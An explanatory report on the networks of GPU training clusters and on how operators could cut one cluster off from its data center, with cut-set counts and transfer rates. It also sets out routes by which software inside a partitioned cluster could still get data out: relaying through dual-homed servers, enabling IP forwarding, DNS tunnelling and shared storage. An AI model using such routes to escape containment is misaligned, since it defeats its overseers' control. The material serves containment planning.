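# Partitioning a GPU training cluster from the rest of its data center

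## What networks does a GPU training cluster use?

A GPU training cluster is a group of servers that train one AI model together, often for weeks at a time. It often shares a building with other equipment, such as storage systems, servers that answer users' requests and sometimes other training clusters. Several networks connect to it, and they differ greatly in speed and purpose. Partitioning the cluster means blocking the traffic between it and everything outside while leaving its power on, so its GPUs may well keep computing. Whether operators can do this without disturbing co-located workloads (computing jobs in the same facility that don't run on the cluster) depends first on what each network carries and where it leads.

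### Servers, racks and switches

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many calculations in parallel, which suits the matrix multiplications in a neural network. A server, or node, holds several GPUs (often eight) along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. A rack is a cabinet that holds servers, and newer systems are designed as whole racks. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a guide for cloud providers, describes a rack with 18 trays of four GPUs each.

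Switches connect the servers. A switch receives packets of data on one port and sends them out on another according to their address. No single switch has enough ports for a large cluster, so engineers arrange switches in layers. Servers plug into leaf switches, which connect to one another through a layer of spine switches. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of the 2026 blueprint for the company's DGX SuperPOD clusters, calls for 8 leaf and 4 spine switches to join 576 GPUs on the fastest network. For 9,216 GPUs, it calls for 128 leaf and 72 spine switches.

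### Why the GPUs have to communicate

Training repeats a short cycle, called a step, many times. In each step, the GPUs run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), work backward from the errors to calculate how each parameter should change (the backward pass, which produces the gradients), and then update the parameters.

A large model does not fit on one GPU. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, on a cluster of 63 servers and 504 GPUs. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would take up 204 gigabytes, but each GPU in that cluster has only 192 gigabytes of memory. Gradients and the optimizer's working data also need memory. Even if it all fit, one GPU could not process trillions of tokens (fragments of words) in a useful amount of time.

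Engineers therefore divide the work, and each way of dividing it creates its own traffic. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, calculate the amounts for a very small model of about 128 million parameters:

- In data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. Once per update the GPUs add up their gradients, 256 megabytes on each.
- In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold successive layers of the model. About 50 megabytes of intermediate results cross each boundary on the forward pass, and the same amount returns on the backward pass.
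- In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of each single layer. They have to combine 50 megabytes of partial results twice per layer on the forward pass, which in the example comes to one exchange every 1.5 milliseconds.

Large training runs mix all of these. Adding up the gradients is a collective operation, meaning every GPU in the group contributes and none can proceed until all have taken part. The usual form is the all-reduce, often carried out in a ring. Each of the *p* GPUs splits its *M* bytes of gradients into *p* chunks and passes chunks to its neighbor. The chunks go around the ring once while the GPUs add to them, and once more to distribute the finished sums. Each GPU sends 2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M* bytes, which is less than twice the size of the gradients however many GPUs take part. With eight GPUs and 256 megabytes of gradients, each GPU sends 448 megabytes per update.

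Steps take longer in the largest runs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports an average step time of about 20 seconds at Meta. The GPUs there therefore complete a full gradient exchange about three times a minute, and make smaller exchanges within each step far more often.

### The networks one by one

The shortest links run inside the server or rack. NVLink, NVIDIA's proprietary connection between GPUs, lets one GPU read and write another's memory. For the Vera Rubin generation, Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU inside the rack, counting both directions, compared with 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) a second between racks. Because of this difference, engineers usually keep tensor parallelism on NVLink. NVLink packets have no IP addresses (Black, 2026, *AI Server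 Clusters*), so ordinary routers cannot forward them, and training data on NVLink has no direct way out of the cluster.

The backend fabric connects GPUs in different servers so that they can work together on training. It relies on remote direct memory access (RDMA). In ordinary networking, the operating system handles the data at both ends, often copying it several times, and at hundreds of gigabits a second that work becomes a bottleneck. With RDMA, the network card reads or writes the other machine's memory itself, and in GPU clusters it can access GPU memory directly. Because this traffic bypasses the operating system, firewall software running there cannot inspect it, so a barrier against it has to be in the network card or a switch.

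Most RDMA traffic uses either InfiniBand or RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE). InfiniBand has RDMA built in and uses its own cards, cables and switches. A central program, the subnet manager, assigns addresses and routes for the whole network. RoCE runs over Ethernet, which ordinary data-center networks also use. RoCE version 1 works only within one local Ethernet network, but version 2 wraps each message in UDP/IP packets, which routers can forward between networks. A RoCE version 2 backend can therefore exchange packets with the rest of the building wherever cables and routes allow it, whereas an InfiniBand backend needs a gateway, or a server connected to both networks, to pass data to Ethernet.

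The storage fabric links the servers to the systems that hold training data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model and its training state). Lablup's cluster has a dedicated RoCE storage network that runs at 200 gigabits a second. The edition of NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for the older DGX B300 servers describes separate storage switches. In the newer design, storage shares its Ethernet switches with other traffic, and only software keeps the two apart. Black describes a further development in which operators attach storage to the backend fabric, which then connects to machines that may also serve other clusters.

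The frontend network is the ordinary data-center network that connects the cluster to outside users and systems. Users go through it to reach the cluster's schedulers, which are programs such as Slurm and Kubernetes that assign jobs to servers. The cluster's services use it to fetch software and data from outside. It also carries in-band management traffic, which comes from administrative tasks, such as installing software on a server, that are done over the production network. In NVIDIA's design for cloud providers, the frontend network connects to the outside world through a group of edge machines that includes firewalls.

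The out-of-band management network provides access to equipment when the other networks fail. Every server has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate processor that lets administrators restart the machine even if its operating system has crashed. The out-of-band network connects these controllers and the management ports of switches, storage systems and power equipment. It typically runs at only one gigabit a second per device. NVIDIA recommends giving it a dedicated uplink so that administrators have a second way into the cluster. Blocking only the frontend network would leave the cluster reachable through that uplink.

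The ports on a single tray show how lopsided the arrangement is. A tray of four GB300 GPUs in NVIDIA's cloud design has 3,200 gigabits a second of capacity to the backend fabric, 400 to the frontend network (which in this design carries storage traffic as well) and 1 to out-of-band management. Vendors use a variety of names for the same networks:

| Network | What it connects | Usual technology | Other names |
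|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | GPUs in one server or rack | Proprietary to NVIDIA | Scale-up network |
| Backend fabric | GPUs in different servers | InfiniBand or RoCE | Compute fabric, scale-out, east-west, cluster interconnect |
| Storage fabric | Servers and storage systems | RoCE or InfiniBand | Storage network |
| Frontend network | Servers, schedulers, users, the outside | Ethernet | North-south, tenant access network |
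| Out-of-band management network | Management ports of all equipment | Slow Ethernet | OOB, IPMI or secure management network |

### One training step and one checkpoint

In a real cluster that Lablup measured, each server spent around 25 minutes before the first training step reading about 200 gigabytes of checkpoint and training data over the storage fabric. After that, the servers read their training data from their own memory, and traffic on the storage fabric dropped almost to zero.

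A step then begins with text already inside the server. During the forward and backward passes, the eight GPUs in each server combine their partial results over NVLink. The servers exchange gradients over the backend fabric, here InfiniBand with eight 400-gigabit-per-second ports per server, and one slow server can delay the entire job. Finally, each GPU updates its share of the parameters without using a network. The frontend and out-of-band networks carry none of the model's data in this cycle, but the monitoring system collects readings from every server every 30 seconds. Avesani and colleagues assign this kind of traffic to the frontend.

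An ordinary step on this cluster moves its data over NVLink and the backend fabric and hardly uses anything else. Salpekar and colleagues describe a less self-contained system at Meta, in which groups of GPUs report to a coordination service at the start of every step to establish which groups are healthy. The job also writes a small file at every step to record its position in the training data.

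Checkpoints travel over the storage fabric instead. On Lablup's cluster, a checkpoint was due about every 2 hours and 13 minutes during the main phase of training. The GPUs pause briefly while each server copies its part of the model and optimizer state from GPU memory into a reserved area of main memory. The operating system then sends about 20 gigabytes per server, 1.3 terabytes in all, to the storage system. The transfer finishes within tens of seconds. Its average rate was only 16 percent of what the storage system can absorb, because write requests spent 93 percent of their time waiting in a queue. After a failure, the servers load the checkpoint back from storage, which took a median of 31 minutes.

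Meta's job saves far more often, every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step. The parallel copies of the model are identical, so only one of them has to write its parameters to storage. In both systems, the storage fabric is nearly idle most of the time but essential during the brief saves.

### The four zones in NIST's draft

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on AI data center security, SP 800-239, on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides an AI data center into four functional zones, adapted from an earlier NIST scheme for scientific supercomputers.

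The computing zone contains the servers that prepare data, train models and run them for users, along with NVLink and the backend fabric. The data storage zone holds datasets, models and checkpoints, and the storage fabric connects it to the computing zone. The access zone is the outer edge of the frontend network, where users and administrators log in, a gateway receives requests to AI models, and data transfer nodes bring in outside datasets. The management zone contains the schedulers, monitoring and administrative tools, and it reaches the servers in-band over the frontend network and out-of-band through the BMCs. Guo and Tomlinson consider the out-of-band route a serious risk because a BMC can change a server's startup settings and install firmware independently of the operating system.

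The match is loose because the zones group functions, while a partition has to follow cables and addresses. One storage zone may serve several clusters, and a single management zone may control every server in the building. A partition around one cluster would divide the computing zone and cross its links to the other three zones. The draft also leaves out the physical building, power and cooling, which NIST is covering in separate work.

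The draft concludes that established standards, guidelines and best practices specific to AI data-center security are lacking. Guo and Tomlinson offer a threat analysis and basic recommendations as groundwork for such guidelines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines where the assumptions behind widely used general standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, do not hold for AI. NIST, NSA and CISA have since published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI systems act outside their instructions. The practices include shutting down undesired activity and verifying containment before work resumes. The document is guidance on handling incidents, not a security standard for data centers.

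### Three kinds of cut

"Partitioning" a cluster can mean three things. This report is mainly about one of them, cutting a single cluster off from everything outside it. This leaves NVLink and the backend fabric working inside the cluster but blocks every network that leads out, normally the frontend, the out-of-band management network and the connection to any storage outside the cluster.

Partitioning can also mean separating two tenants, which are customers or teams whose servers share one backend fabric. Both tenants use the same switches, and both are supposed to keep working after they are separated. Guo and Tomlinson list data leaks between tenants and competition for shared capacity among the dangers of sharing. Products differ in how much sharing they support. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* allows for several teams on one system but states that the design does not currently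 support multiple tenants. If a cluster shares its backend with a neighbor, operators who want to isolate it from everything outside must also separate the two on that fabric.

The partition can also separate parts of a single job, which interrupts the gradient exchange. Operators can cause this by accident if they place the boundary around one building. Meta's network joins the GPUs of several nearby buildings into one RoCE fabric, with direct links between the top layers of switches in each, and Salpekar and colleagues place different copies of the model in different buildings. Blocking all traffic into and out of one building would split that job in two and leave tens of thousands of GPUs working on the same model outside the partition.

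## How separate are these networks in real clusters?

Two networks are physically separate when they use different network cards, cables and switches. A packet on one can reach the other only if a machine connected to both forwards it. Networks are logically separate when they share switches and only the switch configuration keeps their packets apart. To isolate a cluster, operators can turn off the ports of a physically separate network without touching the other networks. On shared switches they have to edit the configuration, and a mistake can disconnect the wrong machines or leave a path open.

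Most large operators that have published their designs give the backend fabric its own switches, though at least one cloud provider has run its GPU traffic over the same switches as everything else. Operators agree much less about how to handle storage and management traffic.

### Meta's separate backend

Meta began with a few racks of GPU servers connected to one central Ethernet switch, according to *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao et al., 2024). The racks ran RoCE version 1, which routers cannot forward. The single switch limited the number of GPUs and had no backup, so Meta soon replaced it with layers of switches and moved to version 2. In this backend network, rack switches connect to a spine layer to form what Meta calls an AI Zone, and another layer connects the zones in a building. The network within a zone is non-blocking, with enough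 capacity for every GPU to send at full speed at once. Capacity between zones is lower, so Meta's scheduler tries to place each job so that little of its traffic crosses zones.

The frontend has its own rack switches and layers of switches above them. It connects to the storage systems and carries incoming training data, checkpoints and logs. Every training rack plugs into both networks. In Meta's Grand Teton server, which holds eight H100 GPUs, the two networks' cards sit in different trays. The frontend cards are next to the two CPUs, and the eight RDMA cards, one for each GPU, are in another tray with the internal switches that connect them to the GPUs.

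Meta separated the two networks early, mostly because it expected them to evolve independently. Gangidi and colleagues add that the two kinds of traffic have different, often conflicting requirements, so separating them made it easier to design routing for each. They also wanted an ideal environment for RoCE, which is sensitive to delay.

Meta's routing changes illustrate the second of these reasons, because on a shared network each change would have put every other user of the switches at risk. Ordinary data-center switches spread traffic over parallel links by assigning each flow to a link roughly at random. This balances the load when there are many small flows, but a training job produces a few enormous ones, which arrive in bursts lasting milliseconds and can use all of a network card's bandwidth. Meta tried fixed paths instead, and Meta (2024) reports that when jobs occupied only part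 of a rack, the resulting congestion slowed training by more than 30 percent. The company then doubled the capacity above the rack switches as a stopgap. Later it had the switches read an extra field in each RoCE packet to split the traffic more finely, which, together with a change to the communication software, improved all-reduce performance by up to 40 percent.

Gangidi and colleagues don't include security among their reasons for separating the networks. The split may still be useful for security, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a barrier designed to keep data from moving between the networks.

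Meta has kept this arrangement while building much larger clusters. At its 2025 networking conference, the company reported that its RoCE clusters had grown from 4,000 to 24,000 to 129,000 GPUs in less than two years. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer cluster, with 83,000 GB200 GPUs in five buildings, that still uses two networks. Each GPU has 800 gigabits a second of capacity on the RDMA backend and 200 on the Ethernet frontend. The site also houses storage systems and ordinary CPU servers that prepare training data.

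### NVIDIA's DGX SuperPOD

The DGX SuperPOD is NVIDIA's reference design for clusters of its DGX servers. The version for B300 servers, which have eight GPUs each, has four networks, some of which are physically separate and others only logically separate.

The backend, which NVIDIA calls the compute fabric, has its own switches. In the InfiniBand edition, it connects 576 servers, or 4,608 GPUs, in groups of 72. Within a group, GPUs in the same position in each server are one hop apart because their network cards plug into the same leaf switch. Traffic between groups, or between GPUs in different positions, goes through the spine.

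According to NVIDIA, every GPU in the Ethernet edition, for 512 servers, has two 400-gigabit connections, each to a different set of switches. The two sets, called planes, are not connected at any higher layer. If a switch in one plane fails, the job continues at half its bandwidth. The planes are physically separate, but both belong to the backend and every GPU uses both, so shutting one down would slow the job without isolating anything.

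Storage also has its own switches, which customers can order as InfiniBand or as Ethernet with RoCE. The one exception to the physical separation is a slower tier of file storage, which servers reach through the in-band network.

The other two networks are in-band management and out-of-band management. The in-band network serves as the frontend in this design, handling traffic that includes user logins and connections to outside data sources. The out-of-band network has its own small leaf switches, but these connect to a spine that it shares with the in-band network. From the spine on, NVIDIA separates the two logically with VXLAN and EVPN, which let shared Ethernet switches carry several virtual networks. NVIDIA argues that logical separation is enough to protect the management ports because ordinary users never need direct access to them.

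That is a reasonable way to deal with curious users, but an out-of-band network is normally meant to work when the main one doesn't. In the SuperPOD, an operator who shut down the shared spine switches to isolate the cluster would also lose the route to the servers' management controllers. The out-of-band network also carries the compute fabric's management traffic, so the operator would lose the usual means of reconfiguring that fabric at the same time. The design also announces routes for both virtual networks to the customer's own network, so they share an exit.

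IBM followed the H100 version of the SuperPOD design when it built Blue Vela, a training cluster that began to come online in April 2024. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) lists four networks: InfiniBand for the GPUs, a second InfiniBand network for storage, in-band Ethernet at 100 gigabits a second and out-of-band Ethernet at 1 gigabit a second. Each server has ten InfiniBand cards, eight for the GPUs and two for storage. IBM runs a separate copy of the management software for each InfiniBand network, so a fault or a wrong setting in one need not affect the other. This makes Blue Vela one of the most thoroughly divided clusters described in published work.

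### Where the storage traffic goes

*DualPath* (2026), a paper on storage bottlenecks in AI systems, calls isolating compute networks from storage networks a fundamental principle of modern AI data centers. The reason is again performance, because a server reading a large dataset or writing a checkpoint of several terabytes could otherwise delay the exchange between GPUs and hold up the whole job.

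In many large clusters, storage traffic stays off the backend but shares the frontend with other traffic. Meta and Alibaba both connect their storage systems to the frontend. Each server in Alibaba's HPN network has nine network cards. Eight serve the GPUs and connect to the backend, which can join 15,000 GPUs. The ninth connects to the frontend, which carries both storage traffic and inference, meaning requests to models already in use, according to Zhai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Network Infrastructure Research for the Era of Large Language Models*.

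*Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes the same arrangement on a cluster of AMD processors, which has two physically separate networks. One carries only the collective operations of training, while training data, checkpoints and cluster management traffic use the other, which runs at about 200 gigabits a second between any server and the storage system.

Google's current design has a dedicated RDMA fabric called Virgo, which can link 134,000 TPU 8t chips. The racks also connect to Jupiter, Google's general data-center network, for storage and ordinary computing services. In *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) give the same main reason as Meta for separating the networks, that each can change without disrupting the others. But they also write that Jupiter connects multiple sites for very large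 training runs. In those runs, part of the job's traffic crosses Jupiter, so blocking Jupiter at one site would split the job as well as cut it off from storage.

Smaller clusters often put storage on the backend network instead. The cluster in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) uses one 100-gigabit InfiniBand network for both communication between servers and access to storage, with separate 1-gigabit Ethernet for management and 10-gigabit Ethernet for outside traffic. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) reports that the Graz site of a shared Austrian system also uses a single 400-gigabit InfiniBand network for file storage and communication between GPUs. To cut off storage in such a cluster, operators would have to find and block the storage servers' ports or addresses, because shutting down the network would also cut off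 communication between the GPUs.

Small clusters probably merge networks because it saves cards, cables and switches. Merging also changes the effect of closing the frontend. This stops the job from saving checkpoints outside the cluster if storage is on the frontend, but the job could keep saving them if storage is on the backend. Data could then still leave the cluster through the storage system if other clusters use it too.

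### Shared clouds

Cloud companies have a reason to avoid dedicated networks, since they want to rent the same servers for different purposes from week to week. IBM's earlier system, Vela, came online in 2022 as part of the company's public cloud. Its GPU servers exchange data over Ethernet switches that also carry other traffic. When IBM added RoCE in 2023, it had to keep the GPU traffic fast on these shared switches.

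IBM's solution uses one byte in the header of each packet. The sending server writes a six-bit code there that marks the packet as RoCE, and the switches put marked packets in a separate queue with a reserved share of the bandwidth. If the queue grows too long, a switch sets the remaining two bits as a warning. The receiving card then sends a message back to the sender, which slows down before the network starts to lose packets. In a test on 1,024 GPUs with 8-megabyte messages, direct transfers between GPUs over RoCE ran at 2 gigabytes a second, compared with 0.2 gigabytes a second for ordinary TCP.

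Gershon and colleagues write that this mechanism "isolates" RoCE traffic, a word that could mislead someone planning a partition. The code in the header determines how long a packet waits, not where it may go. Rules about which servers can reach one another would have to come from elsewhere, such as the software-defined network that IBM runs on top of the switches.

Vela also shows that a training cluster may have no fixed boundary. IBM runs its workloads in virtual machines and constantly moves servers between training and inference clusters as demand changes, so a training cluster there is whichever servers the software has currently assigned to it. Operators who wanted to partition it would need an up-to-date list of servers from the cloud's control software, since they could learn little from a rack's position.

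Oracle makes even less distinction between frontend and backend. Oracle's *Introduction* to its multiplanar network describes its system at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where an 800-gigabit network card can split its capacity into four 200-gigabit links, each leading to a different plane of switches. A central program calculates many possible paths between every pair of cards, and the sending card chooses among them and writes each hop of the route into the packet's address. If one plane fails or becomes congested, the cards move their traffic to another. The planes provide speed and resilience, as in NVIDIA's Ethernet design, and do not divide a frontend from a backend. Oracle uses the same method for RDMA traffic in AI clusters and for ordinary TCP/IP traffic.

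Oracle says it also offers RDMA on some of its frontend servers. RDMA is therefore no longer a reliable sign that a machine belongs to a backend fabric, and an inventory that identifies backend machines by protocol could include the wrong ones.

Microsoft's large AI sites use the more familiar design. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes an Ethernet backend with two layers of switches and 800 gigabits a second between GPUs. It runs on SONiC, a switch operating system that Microsoft developed. Meta also chose Ethernet partly to reuse design components and tools from its existing data centers. Two networks can therefore have entirely separate hardware and still depend on the same software and administrators, so physical separation doesn't protect against a mistake someone makes in a shared tool.

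The table covers the designs above in which the backend has its own switches. "Physical" means different switches and cables, and "shared" means the same ones.

| Cluster or design | Backend and frontend | Backend and storage | Storage and frontend | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's RoCE clusters | Physical | Physical | Shared | Gangidi and colleagues |
| Google Virgo and Jupiter | Physical | Physical | Shared | Siman-Tov and Singh |
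| Alibaba HPN | Physical | Physical | Shared | Zhai and colleagues |
| AMD training cluster | Physical | Physical | Shared | *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* |
| SuperPOD with B300 | Physical | Physical | Physical, except for slower file storage | NVIDIA |
| IBM Blue Vela | Physical | Physical | Physical | Gershon and colleagues |
| 100-gigabit InfiniBand cluster | Physical | Shared | Physical | *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* |

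A physically separate backend is usually reserved for training and carries no frontend traffic, but multiple training jobs share it. Zhai and colleagues found that on some of Alibaba's production clusters, 36.3 percent of jobs competed with another job for communication capacity at some point, mostly on the links between servers.

### Why a separate backend is not an isolated one

In all of these designs, the GPU servers connect to the backend and to at least one other network. Even if no cable joins the switches of the two networks, each server has a network card on both and memory that both cards can use.

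Suppose a program on one server is trying to send a file out of the cluster, but someone has blocked that server's frontend port. The program can send the file over the backend to a second server whose frontend port still works. A program there receives the file into memory and sends it out through the frontend card in new packets. No packet crosses from one network to the other, so the incompatible packet formats of InfiniBand and Ethernet don't prevent the transfer. The switches on both networks carry only traffic that their rules allow.

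A server can also forward packets from one network card to another without a special program, if its operating system allows it. Linux leaves this feature off by default, but container software often turns it on, and whoever controls the server can change the setting. Relying on this setting to keep the networks separate therefore means trusting the software inside the cluster, which is unwise if that software is the reason for the partition.

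Normal training constantly moves information between the networks. Text arrives over the frontend or the storage fabric, and its effect on the model travels over the backend as gradients. The checkpoint later saved to storage contains the combined result of those exchanges. Data can also leave the building through storage. Lablup's cluster-management software presents several kinds of storage, including cloud storage, to a job as ordinary network drives, so a job could send data to the cloud by saving a file, without opening an outside connection itself.

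Machines other than GPU servers also join networks. Blue Vela's management servers, which handle logins, job scheduling and security, each have two cards on the InfiniBand storage fabric, four fast Ethernet links and a port on the out-of-band network. In the SuperPOD, the servers that run NVIDIA's fabric management software plug into the compute fabric's switches. These machines are few and contain no GPUs, so they would be easy to leave off a list of the cluster's equipment.

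Any server connected to both networks can carry data out for all the others, because the backend lets every server reach every other. Ardestani and colleagues describe hosts with two GPUs each, all connected to both networks, so a cluster of 83,000 GPUs has about 41,500 such hosts. If operators closed the frontend connections of all but one, the other servers could still send data out through it, though more slowly. One host has 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second of frontend capacity, enough to send out the 204 gigabytes of weights in the Solar Open model in about four seconds.

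A physically separate backend still makes it much easier to partition the cluster. Operators can close the frontend at its own switches without disturbing the gradient exchange, and if the backend serves only one cluster, they may not have to change anything on it. But they have to close every connection outside the backend at a point that the servers' own software can't override, such as a switch port or a network card with its own processor. The AMD cluster's servers connect to their second network through cards of this kind.

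## Which connections would have to be cut?

To find every connection between a cluster and its surroundings, an operator can treat the facility as a graph. Each device that can pass data on, such as a server, switch, storage system or router, is a point, and each link between two devices is a line. A cut set is a set of links whose removal leaves no network path between the cluster and everything else.

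The cut set consists of every link with exactly one end in *C*, the set of devices inside the boundary. Finding these links is mechanical once the operator has chosen *C*, but choosing *C* is harder. The GPU servers have to be inside, and users, the internet and co-located workloads have to be outside, but a switch or a storage system could go on either side. Each choice produces a different list of links, and shortening the list often requires including equipment that someone else uses.

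In NVIDIA's SuperPOD for B300 servers, the number of links to cut depends heavily on the choice of *C*. The SuperPOD has 576 servers, each with two ports on the in-band network, two on the storage fabric and three for management controllers (one for the server itself and one for each of two network cards that have their own processors). If *C* contains only the servers and their backend fabric, these ports alone add 4,032 links to the cut set. If *C* contains the whole SuperPOD, with all its switches, high-speed storage and management servers, the cut set may shrink to a few dozen links. NVIDIA (2025) assumes 32 links to the customer's file servers, and the recommended minimum for the outside connection is another two.

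The graph also has to include indirect paths. A server with ports on two networks counts as a connection between them, and so does a storage system that machines on both sides can use. It is safer to draw each shared switch, such as those in the SuperPOD's Ethernet spine, as one point than as a separate point for each virtual network, because separate points would hide any path that a configuration error opens.

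The capacity of a cluster's cut sets also limits how fast data can leave. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the greatest possible flow between two points equals the smallest total capacity of any cut set that separates them. If the smallest total capacity is 200 gigabits a second, the cluster cannot send data out faster than that, however fast its internal networks are.

### What crosses the boundary

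The most obvious connections to cut are the edge uplinks, which run from the cluster's Ethernet switches to the organization's network and usually on to the internet. NVIDIA suggests that customers whose optical equipment doesn't match NVIDIA's add a pair of border switches there, but it doesn't count these switches as part of the SuperPOD. A diagram of the SuperPOD alone would therefore omit the last switches before the organization's network.

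Storage can provide another path out of the cluster. The SuperPOD has high-speed storage for training data and checkpoints, and slower user storage for home directories, logs and shared files. NVIDIA notes that customers often use their existing file servers for user storage. These servers plug into the cluster's own leaf switches, so traffic between them and the cluster doesn't pass through the edge uplinks. If the servers also hold files for other departments, the path through them stays open when the uplinks are closed.

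People reach the cluster through login servers and schedulers. In the SuperPOD, two Slurm login servers and three Kubernetes management servers connect to both the in-band network and storage. Two more servers, which install and manage software on the GPU servers, connect to the in-band and out-of-band networks. If these seven machines serve only one cluster, the operator can put them inside *C* and cut their users' connections instead. A scheduler that controls several clusters has to stay outside, so the cut set includes its connection to every GPU server in *C*.

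Identity services check who is logging in, and name services (DNS) translate machine names into network addresses. Guo and Tomlinson place both in the management zone, and organizations commonly run one set for all their computers. These services exchange little data, so a planner could easily overlook them. But a DNS server normally forwards queries it can't resolve to other servers on the internet, and a program can smuggle out data by encoding it in the names it looks up. This is slow, but it works through a firewall that blocks everything except DNS.

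Data transfer nodes, by contrast, exist to move large datasets quickly between outside systems and the cluster's storage. Guo and Tomlinson consider monitoring and logging essential on these nodes. If the same GPUs also answer users' requests, the gateway that distributes those requests is another connection across the partition, and the models' answers leave through it.

Management links are numerous but slow. NVIDIA's parts list for the 576-server SuperPOD includes 3,290 copper connections to 69 small out-of-band switches. Each switch has two faster links toward the spine, so an operator could cut those 138 links instead of the 3,290. NVIDIA also expects the customer to provide a building management system that integrates with the cluster, which may add a connection to the power and cooling controls.

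Finally, the backend fabric may continue into other halls or buildings, because a spine switch with spare ports is a natural place to attach more GPUs. An operator who assumes that the backend stays in one room could miss the largest connection out of the cluster.

### Two clusters in Juniper's lab

Juniper, a maker of network equipment, has published a design small enough to work through in full. The company tested it in its AI Innovation Lab in Sunnyvale, California, according to Juniper's *About this Document*. Juniper's *Solution Architecture* describes two clusters that share a frontend network and a storage fabric but have separate backend fabrics. Cluster 1 has servers with NVIDIA A100 GPUs, while Cluster 2 has some servers with NVIDIA H100 GPUs and others with AMD MI300X GPUs. Juniper's *JVD Test Report Brief* lists four servers of each type in Cluster 2.

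To isolate Cluster 2 while keeping its training traffic running, the operator would include its eight GPU servers and backend switches in *C*. Juniper divides the servers into two groups, each with one leaf switch per GPU position. With eight GPUs per server, that makes 16 leaf switches. Juniper's *Solution Architecture* for AMD servers and VAST storage describes a related design that connects the leaf switches through four spine switches, for a total of 20 switches.

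According to the same document, each MI300X server has one 100-gigabit link to the frontend, one 200-gigabit link to storage and eight 400-gigabit links to the backend. Juniper's *Solution Implementation* confirms that the frontend and storage fabrics are unchanged in the two-cluster design. The count below assumes that the H100 servers connect in the same way and that every server and backend switch has one management port.

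| Connection from Cluster 2 | Links to cut | Total capacity | Is the equipment at the other end shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU servers to frontend leaf switches | 8 | 800 gigabits a second | Yes |
| GPU servers to storage leaf switches | 8 | 1,600 gigabits a second | Yes |
| Management ports of servers and backend switches | 28 | 28 gigabits a second, at 1 gigabit each | Probably |
| Backend leaf switches to test equipment | At least 4 | Depends on the test | Possibly |
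| Cluster 2's backend to Cluster 1's backend | 0 | None | No |

Each of the 44 links in the first three rows carries traffic only for Cluster 2, although almost all of the switches at the far end also serve Cluster 1. The operator can therefore turn off the ports for these links and leave the shared switches running. Shutting down the frontend and storage switches entirely would disconnect both clusters.

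The test equipment is an Ixia traffic generator, which Juniper plugged into four backend leaf switches to imitate extra GPU traffic. General descriptions of a cluster rarely mention such a machine. If it also has a port on Cluster 1's backend, it connects the two backends, and the zero in the last row is wrong. Juniper's documents are also inconsistent about the headend servers, which run management software and shared tools. One table lists them among the equipment on the GPU backend, but the link counts show them connected only to the frontend. An operator would have to trace the cables to check either connection.

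If the operator cut only the eight frontend links, data could still leave Cluster 2 through the VAST storage system. That system consists of eight devices, each with two 100-gigabit links to the storage fabric and one to the frontend. A program on a GPU server could save a file there, and a computer on the frontend could read it. Up to 800 gigabits a second could leave this way, as much as through the eight frontend links.

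The operator might prefer to include the storage in *C* so that the job can keep saving checkpoints. The eight links between Cluster 2's servers and the storage fabric could then stay connected, but the operator would have to disconnect the storage devices' management ports and eight frontend links, as well as the storage link of every server in Cluster 1. The neighboring Cluster 1 would therefore lose access to its storage.

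Cutting higher up in the frontend does not work either. The tested frontend has two leaf switches and two spine switches, with only eight links between the layers, but two servers on the same leaf switch can exchange packets without using the spine. If both clusters plug into the same leaf switches, as the shared design allows, cutting these eight links would disconnect both clusters from everything beyond the spine, but Cluster 2 could still reach Cluster 1.

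This example is manageable because the backends are separate. Each MI300X server has 3,200 gigabits a second of capacity on the backend and only 300 on the two shared fabrics, so more than 90 percent of its capacity is on a network the operator doesn't have to change. Production clusters are far larger and have firewalls, outside customers and several storage systems, but an operator can build cut sets for them the same way.

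### How quickly data could leave

For a SuperPOD, NVIDIA recommends at least two 100-gigabit uplinks. Together they carry 200 gigabits, or 25 gigabytes, a second in each direction. A 2-terabyte checkpoint could leave in 80 seconds at that rate, or slightly longer because packet headers use some of the bandwidth.

The backend is much faster. NVIDIA's *DGX B300* lists eight single-port backend network cards per server, and the InfiniBand version of the SuperPOD runs each port at 800 gigabits a second per direction. The 576 servers have 4,608 of these ports, which together can carry about 3.7 petabits (461 terabytes) a second. That is 18,432 times the capacity of the two uplinks, the recommended minimum for the cluster's connection to the outside. A single GPU's backend port can carry four times as much as both uplinks combined.

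| Connection | Capacity | Time to move 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| One out-of-band management port | 1 gigabit a second | About 4 hours 27 minutes |
| Two edge uplinks | 200 gigabits a second | 80 seconds |
| 32 links to user storage | 3.2 terabits a second | 5 seconds |
| All backend ports of 576 servers | 3.7 petabits a second | About 4 milliseconds |

These are the shortest possible times. A transfer would take longer if the sender couldn't read the data fast enough, the receiver couldn't store it fast enough, or a long internet route was slower than the uplinks. The backend figure also assumes that every port sends an equal share.

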